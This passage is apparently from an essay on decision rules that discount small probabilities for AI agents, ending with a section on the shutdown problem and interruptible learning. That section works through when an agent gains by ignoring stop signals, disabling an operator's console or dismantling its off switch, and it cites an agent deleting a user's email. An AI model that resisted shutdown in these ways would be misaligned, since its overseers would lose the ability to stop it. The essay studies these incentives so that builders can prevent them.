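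Lexical discounting adds a tie-break. If two options come out equal, the planner compares their ordinary expected values. But this version can still rank a plainly worse option first, as Kosonen shows with a threshold of 3 per cent and two options, A and B:

| Probability of the state | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B pays | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

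B pays at least as much as A in every state and more in one. The chance of $100 is 1 per cent with A and 2 per cent with B, so the planner drops that prize from both. A then has a 50-in-99 chance of $10, worth about $5.05, and B has a 49-in-98 chance, worth $5. The planner chooses A because B replaces a 1 per cent chance of $10 with a chance of $100 that the planner ignores.

The planner can avoid this mistake by dropping unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. A and B then tie, and the tie-break favours B. But what counts as one state can depend on the options under comparison. In another of Kosonen's examples, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100 and the threshold is 2 per cent. Here, option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and nothing otherwise, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 otherwise.

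- Between A and B, the numbers 1 and 2 make no difference to each other and form a single state of 2 per cent, which the planner keeps. A is worth $20 and beats B.
- Between B and C, the number 1 is a state of 1 per cent, which the planner drops. B's $10 beats C's $1.
- Between C and A, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states of 1 per cent, and the planner drops both. C's $1 beats A's nothing.

Every option loses to another, so a planner that compares them in pairs has no best choice. If it instead divides up the states by looking at all three options together, it ignores both lucky numbers and chooses B. It would choose A if C were not available, because the presence of C changes which risks it ignores, even though it does not choose C.

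More promising versions ignore only the extremes of an option's results. Under the rule in Pruss (2022), *How to discount small probabilities*, the planner sets a high and a low limit so that the chance of a result above the high limit, and the chance of one below the low limit, are each at most half the threshold. It then replaces any result beyond a limit with that limit. Pruss gives the example of a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. Each prize is so unlikely that naive discounting would drop them all, although the game is clearly worth playing. Trimming the extremes keeps most of the prizes. Kosonen finds that related rules, which use the chance of a result at least as good or at least as bad as some value, avoid the violations of dominance in her earlier examples.

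### Twenty rare causes of failure

Suppose an agent is about to move a record, and twenty unrelated faults each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of interrupting it. A planner that compares each fault separately with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 ignores them all. But the chance that at least one occurs is about 1 in 5,000, which is twice the threshold.

Martin Smith makes the same objection with a wall that may contain asbestos. One house in 10,000 has asbestos, half of them the blue kind and half the brown. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, a person about to drill into the wall may ignore the danger if blue and brown asbestos count as separate outcomes, but not if they count as one. Always using the most detailed description doesn't solve the problem, because if it included the exact amount and composition of the dust, every outcome would fall below the threshold, leaving nothing from which to calculate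 a value.

One reply is to treat outcomes as the same unless the agent prefers one to the other. If all twenty faults leave the record in the same state, they count as a single outcome with a probability of 1 in 5,000, and the planner has to consider it. But if each fault leaves a slightly different amount of work to redo, they count as separate outcomes again. Pruss's trimming handles this case too, because the planner looks at the combined chance of every result below some value.

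Trimming can still make a planner ignore the worst interruptions. Suppose again that when the agent deletes first, one interruption in ten loses the record, for −100,000 points, and the others score 0. If the probability of interruption is 1 in 5,000, the chance of losing the record is 1 in 50,000. Under Pruss's rule with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the planner trims the lowest 1 in 20,000, so it counts the chance of an interruption correctly but scores a lost record as 0. It values deleting first at 99.98 points and copying first at 98.98, so it deletes first. The true value of deleting first is 97.98, so the planner loses an average of one point per move.

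### A free improvement

Suppose an engineer offers a free update that reduces the chance of an interruption from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. For an agent that deletes records first, the update is worth about 0.1 points per move. But a planner with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 treats both chances as zero, so it has no reason to accept the update.

The tie-break in lexical discounting gives the planner a reason to accept the update, and so would a rule that removes dominated options before any rounding. Kosonen thinks such a filter seems ad hoc, though some people may accept it for the sake of better answers. Neither remedy helps if the update also makes something else worse. If it makes each move worse by 0.01 points, the options no longer tie and neither dominates the other. The planner then refuses the update, giving up 0.1 points to save 0.01.

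Monton replies that expected utility theory violates dominance as well. One gamble sends the player to heaven if a fair coin, tossed forever, lands heads every time, and another sends the player to hell in the same case. Endless heads is possible but has a probability of zero, so the two gambles have the same expected utility, although the first is plainly better. This may be a fair answer about ideal theories, but it is less reassuring for an engineer, because an endless run of heads will never happen in practice, whereas about ten interruptions will happen in a million moves.

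### Repetition and whole policies

Buffon's example of a hopeless gamble shows how small chances add up. A man buys a ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and 10,000 losing tickets. Buffon would bet him at even odds that he will die before he wins. By Buffon's figures, a man of 56 is about as likely to win on a given day as to die, so if neither rate changed, he would have about an even chance of winning before he died. His death rate will rise with age, which favours Buffon. Still, if the man had no chance of winning, Buffon could have offered much longer odds.

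Defenders of rounding down reply that an agent should judge similar choices together. Pruss applies his trimming to policies, so a small chance that comes up often enough is still counted. Suppose the interrupted value of deleting first is −1,000,000 points, and the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100,000. Deleting first is then about 9 points worse per move than copying first, but a planner that rounds down at each move will delete first. For a policy covering a million moves, the chance of at least one interruption is above 99.99 per cent. Trimming removes only the cases with unusually many or few interruptions, and copying first comes out about 9 million points ahead.

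Rounding down also causes problems when a system has many users, because a risk that is negligible for each user can be large for the group. In Kosonen's example, somebody fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a moment of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit someone. If each person's risk is rounded down to zero, firing the gun looks better than not firing it for every individual, but worse for the crowd as a whole. Likewise, each customer of an AI agent might reasonably ignore the chance of losing data, while the company that runs the agent can expect some customers to lose theirs.

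The reply about policies does not settle which decisions belong to the same policy. Lundgren and Stefánsson, who gave the example of a chemical that poses a negligible risk in each of many towns, argue that this problem creates a dilemma. A threshold will either let people ignore risks they should not ignore, such as a person's certain death, or be unusable for agents with ordinary limits on reasoning and information.

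For routine software, the lack of information is less serious than Lundgren and Stefánsson suggest, because an engineer can use the logs to count how often all copies of an agent move records. An unusual action is harder to classify, since a one-off payment might be grouped with all payments, with all irreversible actions, or with every risk of about the same size. As a policy covers more independent decisions, the trimming affects its value less, until the planner is in effect maximising expected value again. The reply about policies gives better answers largely because the threshold then has little effect.

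### Changing plans at a loss

Kosonen regards a money pump as an especially difficult challenge to rounding down. In a money pump, an agent makes a series of trades, each of which it prefers to make, and is certain to end up worse off. The money pump against rounding down works because rounding down violates Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires an agent that prefers X to Y to also prefer a 1 per cent chance of X to a 1 per cent chance of Y, when the other 99 per cent is the same in both cases.

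A planner that rounds down can break this rule while moving a record. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a low-memory warning before the move. Without a warning, deleting first is safe and worth 100 points. After a warning, copying first is worth 99 points, while deleting first is worth 100 if it works but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing the record, which is worth −100,000 points.

Before the move, the chance of a warning followed by a loss is 1 in 100,000. This is below the planner's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the planner ignores it and prefers, by 0.01 points, a plan to delete first whether or not the warning comes. If the warning comes, the chance of a loss rises to 1 in 1,000, which is above the threshold, so the planner has to count it. Deleting first is then worth −0.1 points, and the planner prefers to copy.

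Suppose the planner starts with the plan to copy after a warning, and somebody charges it points for each change of plan. It would give up 0.005 points to switch to deleting first. If the warning then comes, it would give up 50 points to switch back. Whether or not the warning comes, it ends up with less than if it had kept its first plan. It also loses without anyone charging it if changing plans takes time or resources. A planner that maximises expected value prefers copying both before and after the warning, so it never switches.

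Kosonen notes that judging similar choices together does not answer the Independence money pump. Another reply is *resolute choice*, in which the agent keeps to its earlier plan as long as nothing unexpected happens. Because the planner had allowed for the warning, it would still delete the record despite a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing it, which is well above its own threshold. Kosonen judges that combining rounding down with resolute choice has untenable results.

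### Ignoring what is abnormal

Martin Smith thinks that agents may ignore some risks, but not because those risks are improbable. He would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend, despite the tiny chance of killing someone on the way. He would not get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery where one ticket means death, however many blank tickets there were. With enough blanks, the lottery is less likely to kill someone than the drive is, so any probability threshold that permits the drive would also permit the lottery.

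On Smith's account, a death on the drive would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes or a pedestrian running into the road, but the draw of the fatal ticket would not, because that ticket could come up as easily as any other. An outcome is *abnormal* if it would need a special explanation given the agent's evidence, and the more abnormal it is, the lower its *normic risk*. Smith gives normal outcomes rank 0 and more abnormal ones higher ranks. The planner may ignore outcomes above a chosen rank and weights the rest by their ordinary probabilities.

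"X or Y" has the rank of whichever of the two is more normal, since explaining either one is enough to explain why "X or Y" is true:

ab(X or Y) = min{ab(X), ab(Y)}.

Here ab is the degree of abnormality. Outcomes that the planner may ignore therefore never combine into one that it has to consider, unlike in the example of the two colours of asbestos.

The rule sorts interruptions by whether they would need a special explanation, rather than by how probable they are. Suppose a process runs under a memory limit close to what an installation usually needs. The operating system can kill it without anything going wrong, because memory use varies and sometimes exceeds the limit. The kill is a normal outcome, so the planner has to count it even if its probability is one in a million. Suppose instead that radiation flips a bit in the memory of an ordinary server and crashes the process. This would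 need a special explanation, particularly if the memory corrects most such errors, so the planner may ignore the crash even if it is more likely than the kill.

Whether a planner can ignore the possibility of a flipped bit depends on the evidence. If the logs of a large cluster show a crash from a flipped bit every week, another such crash somewhere in the cluster needs no special explanation and has rank 0. If the machines are all alike, a crash on any one of them is as normal as on any other, so by the minimum rule each must have rank 0, as each ticket does in the lottery. A planner on one of these machines therefore has to take the possibility of a flipped bit into account, however many machines the cluster has.

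Abnormal interruptions can also add up to a large probability. If each of the twenty faults is abnormal, then the occurrence of at least one of them is also abnormal, so the planner may ignore a combined risk of 1 in 5,000. Smith acknowledges this problem with the example of a damaged building whose roof rests on twenty supports and falls if any of them fails. If each support's failure were abnormal and had an independent 1 per cent chance of happening, the roof would have an 18 per cent chance of falling, yet its fall would still be abnormal. Smith leaves the problem open. He thinks it would not help to require that a risk be both abnormal and improbable before the planner can ignore it, because every outcome is improbable if described in enough detail. The requirement might work if the planner measured the chance of any outcome at least as bad, as Pruss does, but Smith does not discuss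 that version.

Lundgren and Stefánsson have also criticised this theory, and Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three of their objections. One is that the theory allows dominated choices, since two options can differ only in a state that the agent ignores. Smith suggests using ordinary expected utility to break ties. In his version, the agent ignores the same states for every option, so the tie-break rules out dominated choices. As with lexical discounting, however, it gives the agent no reason to take a precaution that has even a small downside.

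Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that an agent could ignore risks that take little effort to address, such as an easily treated illness with no early symptoms. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility of Lyme disease when booking a trip, but discovering a bite could change that. Similarly, a warning about a failing disk could change what an AI agent may ignore. Without such a warning, the agent may skip a backup that takes a second, although skipping it might be a poor choice on average.

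Lundgren and Stefánsson's last objection is that nobody should ignore severe risks such as dangerous levels of radon in building materials, even though such levels are rare. Smith answers that a low average does not make a high reading abnormal, but that a high reading would be abnormal after a thorough test had found nothing. Similarly, a low crash rate in an agent's logs would not by itself justify ignoring crashes in planning, but a successful check of the machine just before the run might. Ignoring a risk after such a check differs from ignoring it because nobody has evidence about its size.

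Smith accepts that an agent may sometimes ignore even extreme outcomes when they are very unlikely. Suppose one of two routes to the shops passes closer to some diplomatic buildings, so a driver who takes it is slightly more likely to hit an envoy whose absence from peace talks leads to nuclear war. Counting that possibility could outweigh distance and prices, which ought to decide the matter. But the same permission would let an agent ignore the small chance of interruption when it is about to delete the only copy of a valuable database on a machine that has just passed its checks. Smith also lets agents choose by ordinary expected utility if they prefer. On his account, therefore, deleting first and copying first could both be rational, and a builder who wants the agent to copy first would need a further reason to require it.

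## Using the system's own failure rate as the threshold

Thresholds such as Buffon's seem arbitrary because they don't depend on the agent or its decision. An agent's own failure rate seems like a better threshold. Engineers have reason to estimate it anyway, and it seems odd for an agent to plan for a one-in-a-trillion danger when it has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down first. Under this proposal, an agent may ignore anything less likely than its own failure. There are two arguments for it, one about consistency and one about evidence.

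### The consistency argument

The argument from consistency comes up in online discussions of Pascal's mugging, the usual name for threats and offers that combine a tiny probability with enormous stakes, like the stranger's nuclear strike. Suppose a stranger offers an agent a vast reward, and the agent gives the offer a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of being honest. Lightning, an earthquake or a meteor could destroy the agent before it finishes deciding, and each is far more likely than the offer being honest. If the agent leaves these events out of its planning, as nearly everyone does, taking the offer into account seems inconsistent.

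It would be inconsistent if the agent left out lightning because lightning is rare. But the agent may have a different reason, which is that lightning, like any failure with the same probability and the same result under every option, does not affect the choice. Suppose an agent can pay 1 point for a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million points, and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing before it can collect. The failure is a hundred times likelier than the prize. Yet the chance of the prize is still worth

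0.9999 × 10⁻⁶ × 10,000,000 = 9.999 points,

compared with 10 points for an agent that never fails. Paying remains the better option until the chance of failure reaches 90 per cent.

A reader's comment on Kaj Sotala's online essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* applies similar reasoning to the mugger. The reader suggests that if the mugger threatens to destroy the universe, the victim should consider the much greater chance that the mugger dies of a heart attack on the spot. But a one-in-ten-million chance of a heart attack reduces the expected damage by only one part in ten million.

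Failure does matter if accepting the offer makes it more likely. Suppose collecting the prize takes an extra hour, which adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a crash that would destroy work worth 100,000 points. The added risk reduces the expected score by 10 points, so the offer is no longer worth taking. If the work were worth only 100 points, the same risk would reduce the expected score by 0.01 points, and the agent should accept. The two probabilities are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot decide by comparing them.

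Another commenter on Sotala's essay uses a cutoff of one in ten billion. With roughly ten billion people alive, at least one presumably has experiences completely disconnected from reality, and nobody can be sure of not being that person. Someone else replies that people ignore undetectable insanity because they cannot predict which choices would turn out well if they were insane, not because it is rare, and that this would still be true if insanity were more common. Likewise, a planner may leave out a fault that scrambles all its actions alike, even a fairly common one, but that is no reason to leave out rarer events that it can do something about.

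### The evidential argument

Razdan makes the argument from evidence in *Bounding the Long Tail*, a short single-author preprint posted in January 2026. The preprint server links to a later version published by IEEE, the engineering association, but lists no peer-review status for either version.

Razdan wants to protect AI agents from strangers who could control them by promising large enough rewards. Razdan's threshold is the probability that the agent's reasoning is systematically defective, or that the agent is fundamentally mistaken about the decision it faces. Engineers would estimate this probability from component failure rates and past errors. Razdan suggests it might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system.

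Suppose an agent receives evidence for a hypothesis that was initially less likely than such a malfunction. A malfunction could have produced the same evidence, so Razdan concludes that it will always be the better explanation, however much data the agent receives. An agent that took the hypothesis seriously would have to take its own malfunction even more seriously, and could then hardly trust its decision.

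Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let H be the hypothesis, M a malfunction and E the evidence. Then

P(H | E) / P(M | E) = [P(H) / P(M)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | M)].

The first ratio on the right compares how likely H and M were beforehand. The second compares how strongly each predicts the evidence. Razdan relies on the first ratio and says only that a malfunction *can* produce the evidence, not how often it would.

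Suppose H has a prior probability of 10⁻¹² and M has one of 10⁻¹⁰, so malfunction starts out 100 times likelier. If H is true, the agent is sure to see this evidence, but a malfunction would produce exactly this evidence only once in a million cases. The ratio is then

1/100 × 1,000,000 = 10,000,

so H ends up 10,000 times likelier than malfunction. To be likely overall, H also has to do better than more ordinary explanations, such as a lie, but the same rule applies to those.

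Software agents constantly learn facts that were this unlikely beforehand. Suppose an agent stores a random 128-bit idempotency key for a request and then restarts. Before it reads the key, each possible value has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, far below any realistic rate of malfunction. After reading the key, the agent can be almost certain of its value, because a fault that garbled the key would almost certainly have produced some other value. If the agent strictly followed Razdan's rule, it could never learn the key.

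In an online essay, Mark Xu uses his own name as an example. The prior odds that a stranger is named Mark Xu are at best about one to a million. Once he has said his name, most people would accept 20-to-1 odds that it is on his driver's licence. Hearing the name therefore multiplies the odds by 20 million.

The dispute dates back to at least the 18th century, when David Hume argued that testimony cannot establish a miracle. According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), Richard Price replied in 1767 that Hume had underestimated the effect of several independent witnesses, who together can establish a very improbable event even if each is fallible. For example, if each witness multiplies the odds of the event by 1,000, four independent witnesses multiply them by a trillion.

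Independent readings are harder to get when the fault may be in the agent itself. Ten readings that pass through the same faulty memory chip may provide no more evidence than one, but a reading from a separate machine adds to the evidence. Razdan similarly proposes a committee of agents that fail independently and can therefore consider probabilities too small for a single agent. But a second agent's agreement is evidence, so if it can bring a hypothesis back into consideration, evidence can raise a hypothesis above a single agent's threshold after all.

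### When malfunction is the better explanation

If H has a prior of 10⁻¹² and would always produce the evidence, and malfunction (M) has a prior of 10⁻¹⁰, then malfunction is the more likely explanation whenever it would produce the evidence in more than 1 in 100 cases. Suppose the evidence is a one-bit alarm that a malfunctioning agent would see half the time. The ratio of H to M is then 1/100 × 2 = 1/50, so malfunction is 50 times more likely. Reading the bit again would not change this ratio if the malfunction leaves the bit stuck.

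Even then, the agent should not necessarily ignore H. If H and malfunction are the only explanations left, H has a probability of about 2 per cent. That is far too high to ignore if H is a fire in the server room. The agent should check another sensor if it can.

The argument is strongest for probabilities so small that no evidence could overcome them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* describes someone who assigns a probability of one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) to a mugger's claim that he can save a googolplex lives. No experience could persuade this person, because the chance that neurons had spontaneously rearranged themselves to fake it would always be greater. Yudkowsky regards this as a problem for anyone who assigns such probabilities, and his character still refuses the mugger after he opens a fiery portal in the sky. A prior of 10⁻⁶⁸ takes only about 226 bits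 of evidence to overcome, and Yudkowsky estimates that human eyes send the brain a megabit per second. Realistic failure rates are many orders of magnitude higher than that prior.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes a more modest argument, based on the precision of the agent's evidence. It distinguishes known chances, such as those of a fair roulette wheel, from uncertainty about how the world works, such as whether an unfamiliar casino has rigged its wheel. Very small probabilities of the second kind are often too vague to distinguish from nearby values, and the paper argues that an agent may then sometimes treat them as zero. An unreliable agent's evidence might be vague in this way, but its failure rate alone does not show at what probability the vagueness begins. Even an unreliable agent can know that a fair coin has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of landing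 heads 40 times in a row.

Doubt about one's own reasoning can also be a reason to raise an estimate of risk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument is much more likely than that to contain a critical flaw. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. An agent that calculates a one-in-a-trillion risk of deleting the wrong database should likewise raise its estimate to allow for an error in the calculation, rather than round it down.

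### What the rule would permit

Even if the reliability rule were sound, it would not permit an agent to ignore interruption. The rule covers only events less likely than the agent's failure, so it cannot cover that failure itself. Razdan proposes using the rate of defective reasoning as the threshold, but ordinary crashes will usually be much more likely than that. A planner could avoid this conclusion only by repeating the mistake with the twenty rare faults.

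The rule also permits a less reliable agent to ignore larger probabilities. An agent whose reasoning fails once in 100 runs could ignore a one-in-1,000 chance of deleting a customer's data. If engineers then reduced its failure rate to one in 10,000, it would have to take that chance into account. But the data were just as valuable before the improvement, and the agent presumably needed precautions more when it was less reliable.

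Razdan considers the objection that an agent might ignore the risk of a nuclear meltdown, and replies that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than cognitive failure, on realistic estimates. This may be true if the failure rate is 10⁻¹⁰, but Razdan's definition of cognitive failure includes malicious deception, which may be common for an agent that reads messages from strangers. Counting it could raise the threshold to one in 100 or higher. Razdan also replies that specialised safety analyses can use different thresholds outside the agent's everyday decisions. That is sensible engineering, but somebody first has to identify the dangerous decisions, partly by looking at how much damage they could do.

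### A threshold based on lifetime

Sotala's essay bases the threshold on how long an agent will last. Sotala reasons that expected value makes sense for a single choice because, over many similar choices, results tend towards the average. This justification fails if a deal will probably never pay off. Suppose somebody offers to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, and the offer has a 10⁻²¹ chance of being honest. A person who accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that none paid off would be about 0.999999999998. Sotala therefore suggests ignoring a probability P if

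(number of deals with that probability in a lifetime) × P < 1.

For an agent with a constant hazard rate h and one decision per step, this is nearly the reliability rule. If an interruption permanently ends the agent, the agent can expect to make about 1/h decisions, so it ignores any P below h.

A small change in lifetime can then reverse the agent's choice. In one of Sotala's examples, a quick action takes 1 unit of time and averages 2 points per attempt, while a slow one takes 5 units, averages 20 points and succeeds once in 100 attempts. In a lifetime of 1,000 units, the agent can try the slow action 200 times and expect two successes, for a total of 4,000 points, compared with 2,000 from the quick action. In a lifetime of 495 units, it can try the slow action only 99 times and expects 0.99 successes. Because this is less than one, it counts the slow action as worthless and chooses the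 quick one, earning 990 points instead of an average of 1,980.

Unlike the reliability rule, Sotala's rule can let an agent ignore interruption. Suppose an agent will move 1,000 records before it retires, with a 1-in-2,000 chance of interruption during each move. The expected number of interruptions in its lifetime is 0.5, so it ignores the risk and deletes each record before writing the copy. With the values used earlier, this loses about 4 points per move compared with copying first, or 4,000 points in all.

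Sotala admits that a limit of one expected occurrence is probably too high, because it would suggest not wearing seat belts. A lower limit would avoid that result, but Sotala has no objective way to choose one. It is also unclear whose lifetime should count. Sotala asks whether to use a person's lifetime or the whole species'. For software, the options include the lifetime of one process, of all its restarts, or of every copy of the agent.

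### Background uncertainty

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) derives a limit on small probabilities from an agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world. The argument uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both are equally likely to pay at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2. Tarsney proposes that an agent may choose any option that no other option dominates.

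By itself, this principle rules out very little. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. Neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to save two lives but also more likely to cause a death. But suppose the agent cares about the total value in the world and does not know how much there is apart from its own choice. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty.

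The gamble can lift the world to a total of at least x if the background is less than 2 units below x, and can drop it below x if the background is less than 1 unit above x. The gamble's two results are equally likely. If the background is spread widely enough, it is more likely to lie in the 2-unit range than in the 1-unit range for every x. The gamble then makes the world more likely to reach each level of value, so it dominates doing nothing.

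Dominance is harder to achieve for long shots. Tarsney gives an example in which the agent is 95 per cent sure that the background lies within 500 lives of its central value. A gamble has a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if the chance of saving them exceeds 25 per cent, and it dominates doing nothing above about 25.2 per cent. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead, it has the higher expected value above 0.025 per cent but dominates only above about 0.3 per cent. Between those figures, the agent may take the gamble or decline it.

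When the alternative is to save one life for certain, Tarsney finds a probability below which no prize is large enough to make a long shot dominant. This limit is roughly 1 divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. Tarsney thinks this width should be at least a billion lives, which would put the limit at about one in a billion or lower. The limit also depends on what the alternative offers, so it is not a general threshold for ignoring probabilities.

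Greater uncertainty about the world lowers the limit, so the agent has to take smaller probabilities into account. Under the reliability rule, by contrast, a higher failure rate lets an agent ignore larger probabilities. Also, the chance of a crash that wipes out an option's payoff is part of the option itself, so it is not background uncertainty in Tarsney's sense, which covers only value that is independent of the choice and its results.

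Under Tarsney's results, an agent can therefore be required to take an interruption into account. Suppose the agent moving a record has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being interrupted, and always loses 10,000 points if it deletes first and is interrupted. By Tarsney's sufficient condition, copying first dominates if the background uncertainty follows the same kind of distribution as in the lives example and has a 95 per cent range of 14,000 points either side of its centre. An agent that cares only about its own task may have no such uncertainty. Neither order then dominates, and Tarsney's principle permits the agent to delete first even if half of all moves are interrupted.

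## Agents designed to disregard shutdown

An agent's crash rate depends mostly on its hardware and software. The chance that somebody shuts it down also depends on what people want and on what the agent does, since an agent with access to its own machine may be able to tamper with the off switch. Hardly anyone wants an agent to crash, but people may badly want to shut it down, as Summer Yue did while OpenClaw was deleting her email. A planner that counts every interruption as a loss has a reason to prevent shutdowns as well as crashes.

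### Thornley's theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems suggest that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so.

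Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the main case. If the agent leaves the button alone, somebody presses it with probability g. The agent can try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to f, or try to press the button itself, which raises it to h. Suppose the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed. According to the theorem, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to press the button. The theorem assumes that:

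- the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available;
- its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z;
- a higher chance of a better outcome makes an option better;
- moving probability between outcomes to which the agent is indifferent changes nothing;
- the agent plans by backward induction, predicting its later choices and using them to value its present options;
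- the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button.

The last assumption rules out any reluctance to touch the button for its own sake, so the agent compares only the results. Since f is lower than g, preventing the pressing gives the agent a better chance of the outcome it prefers. If V is the value of carrying on and W the value of being stopped, prevention is worth

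(g − f) × (V − W).

This is the value of a precaution against a crash, with g − f as the reduction in the interruption probability.

### Why a small chance of shutdown gives no protection

If prevention takes no resources, only the sign of this product matters, not its size. An agent that prefers to continue will therefore lower the chance of a shutdown even from one in a million to one in two million.

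When prevention does take resources, the agent compares them with the gain. Suppose a single command makes the agent's process ignore the stop signal, and running it takes time worth 0.001 points. If the chance of a shutdown, g, is 1 in 10,000 and V − W is 100 points, the command gains 0.01 points and is worth running. If g is one in a million, the command gains only 0.0001 points and isn't worth running. But if a larger project raises V − W to 100,000 points, the same command gains 0.1 points and is worth running again. A small g therefore protects the off switch only if disabling it takes resources worth more than g × (V − W).

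Agents that care more about the distant future have more to lose from a shutdown. The abstract of an earlier version of *The Shutdown Problem* states that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the shutdown button. For example, an agent that earns 1 point per step values an endless future at 100 points with a discount factor of 0.99, and at 1,000 points with 0.999. Lowering the chance of an immediate shutdown by 1 in 1,000 is worth about 0.1 points to the first agent and 1 point to the second.

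Rounding small probabilities of shutdown down to zero does not solve the problem. A planner that ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 might leave the shutdown button alone on an ordinary day. But when an operator notices something wrong and reaches for the button, the probability of shutdown rises far above that threshold, and the planner starts to take it into account just when people need the button.

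Leaving all interruptions out of an agent's planning model would keep it from tampering with its shutdown button, but would also keep it from taking precautions against crashes. Builders may therefore want an agent that plans for crashes but disregards the possibility of shutdown. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) report in *ShutdownMod* that the seven current AI models they tested usually obeyed requests to stop, but that none did so in every scenario.

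### Compensating the agent for stopping

One way to remove the incentive to prevent shutdown is to make V and W equal. Stuart Armstrong proposed this in 2010 and called it utility indifference. As *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains, an agent that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from continuing. Preventing shutdown therefore gains the agent (g − f) × 0 = 0 points.

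The result depends on when the builder calculates the compensation. In a naive version, the compensation equals the reward the agent would expect once it has reached a state where somebody can press the button. The agent then has no reason to resist shutdown in that state, but it may still have a reason to avoid reaching it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes an agent that finds another use for the button's hardware and could dismantle the button for even a slight benefit. The paper suggests basing the compensation on the reward the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

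Thornley (2025) objects in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that Armstrong's agents behave as if they were certain that nobody will shut them down. The agents therefore have no incentive to keep their ability to respond to shutdown commands. They will also make long-term investments that a shutdown will almost certainly cut short.

### Learning as if nobody had intervened

An agent may also learn from experience to avoid shutdown. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. If operators often stop it in some situation, it may learn to avoid that situation. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied which learning algorithms are safely interruptible, meaning roughly that interruptions during training do not change what the agent finally learns to do. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists two such algorithms,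 Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA.

Both algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

SARSA: r + γ × Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, whichever action the agent then takes. SARSA uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes, even if an operator forces that action.

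Suppose an agent can do a job on a supervised machine, where the last command earns 10 points, or on an unsupervised one, where the job earns 6. Half the time, an operator on the supervised machine replaces the last command with "stop", which earns 0. With no discounting (γ = 1), SARSA estimates the supervised machine's value at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points, so the agent learns to avoid it. Q-learning estimates it at 10, because the best last action is worth 10 whether or not the operator allows it. The modified SARSA also gives 10, because it uses the action the agent would have taken without the override.

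These results depend on how the training data record the intervention. If the operator kills the process and the log shows only that the last command earned no points, Q-learning treats the shutdown as a possible result of the command and lowers its estimate for that command to 5 points, as it would if the machine crashed half the time.

Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt generalised this setting in 2021 with the modified-action decision process. Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving between states. Their model adds the probability P(a | π, s) that an agent with policy π executes action a in state s. The executed action can therefore differ from the one the policy selects, and the chance of an override can depend on the whole policy.

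In this model, algorithms that solve an ordinary decision process equally well can behave differently. Suppose the agent can also disable the operator's console, which takes 1 point off the value of the job on the supervised machine. A method that tries whole policies and keeps the one with the highest actual reward gets 5 points for the supervised machine, 6 for the unsupervised one, and 9 for disabling the console, so it disables the console. Q-learning values the same options at 10, 6 and 9, so it chooses the supervised machine and leaves the console alone. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes both lines of work as ways to make agents that do not resist people modifying their actions.

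A builder can partly control how an agent responds to overrides by choosing its algorithm. This control may be weaker for language-model agents, because their training often rewards the result of a whole run, which is closer to policy search than to Q-learning. The choice of algorithm also does not determine what an agent will do if it infers from a description of its situation that somebody could stop it.

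### Preferences only between runs of the same length

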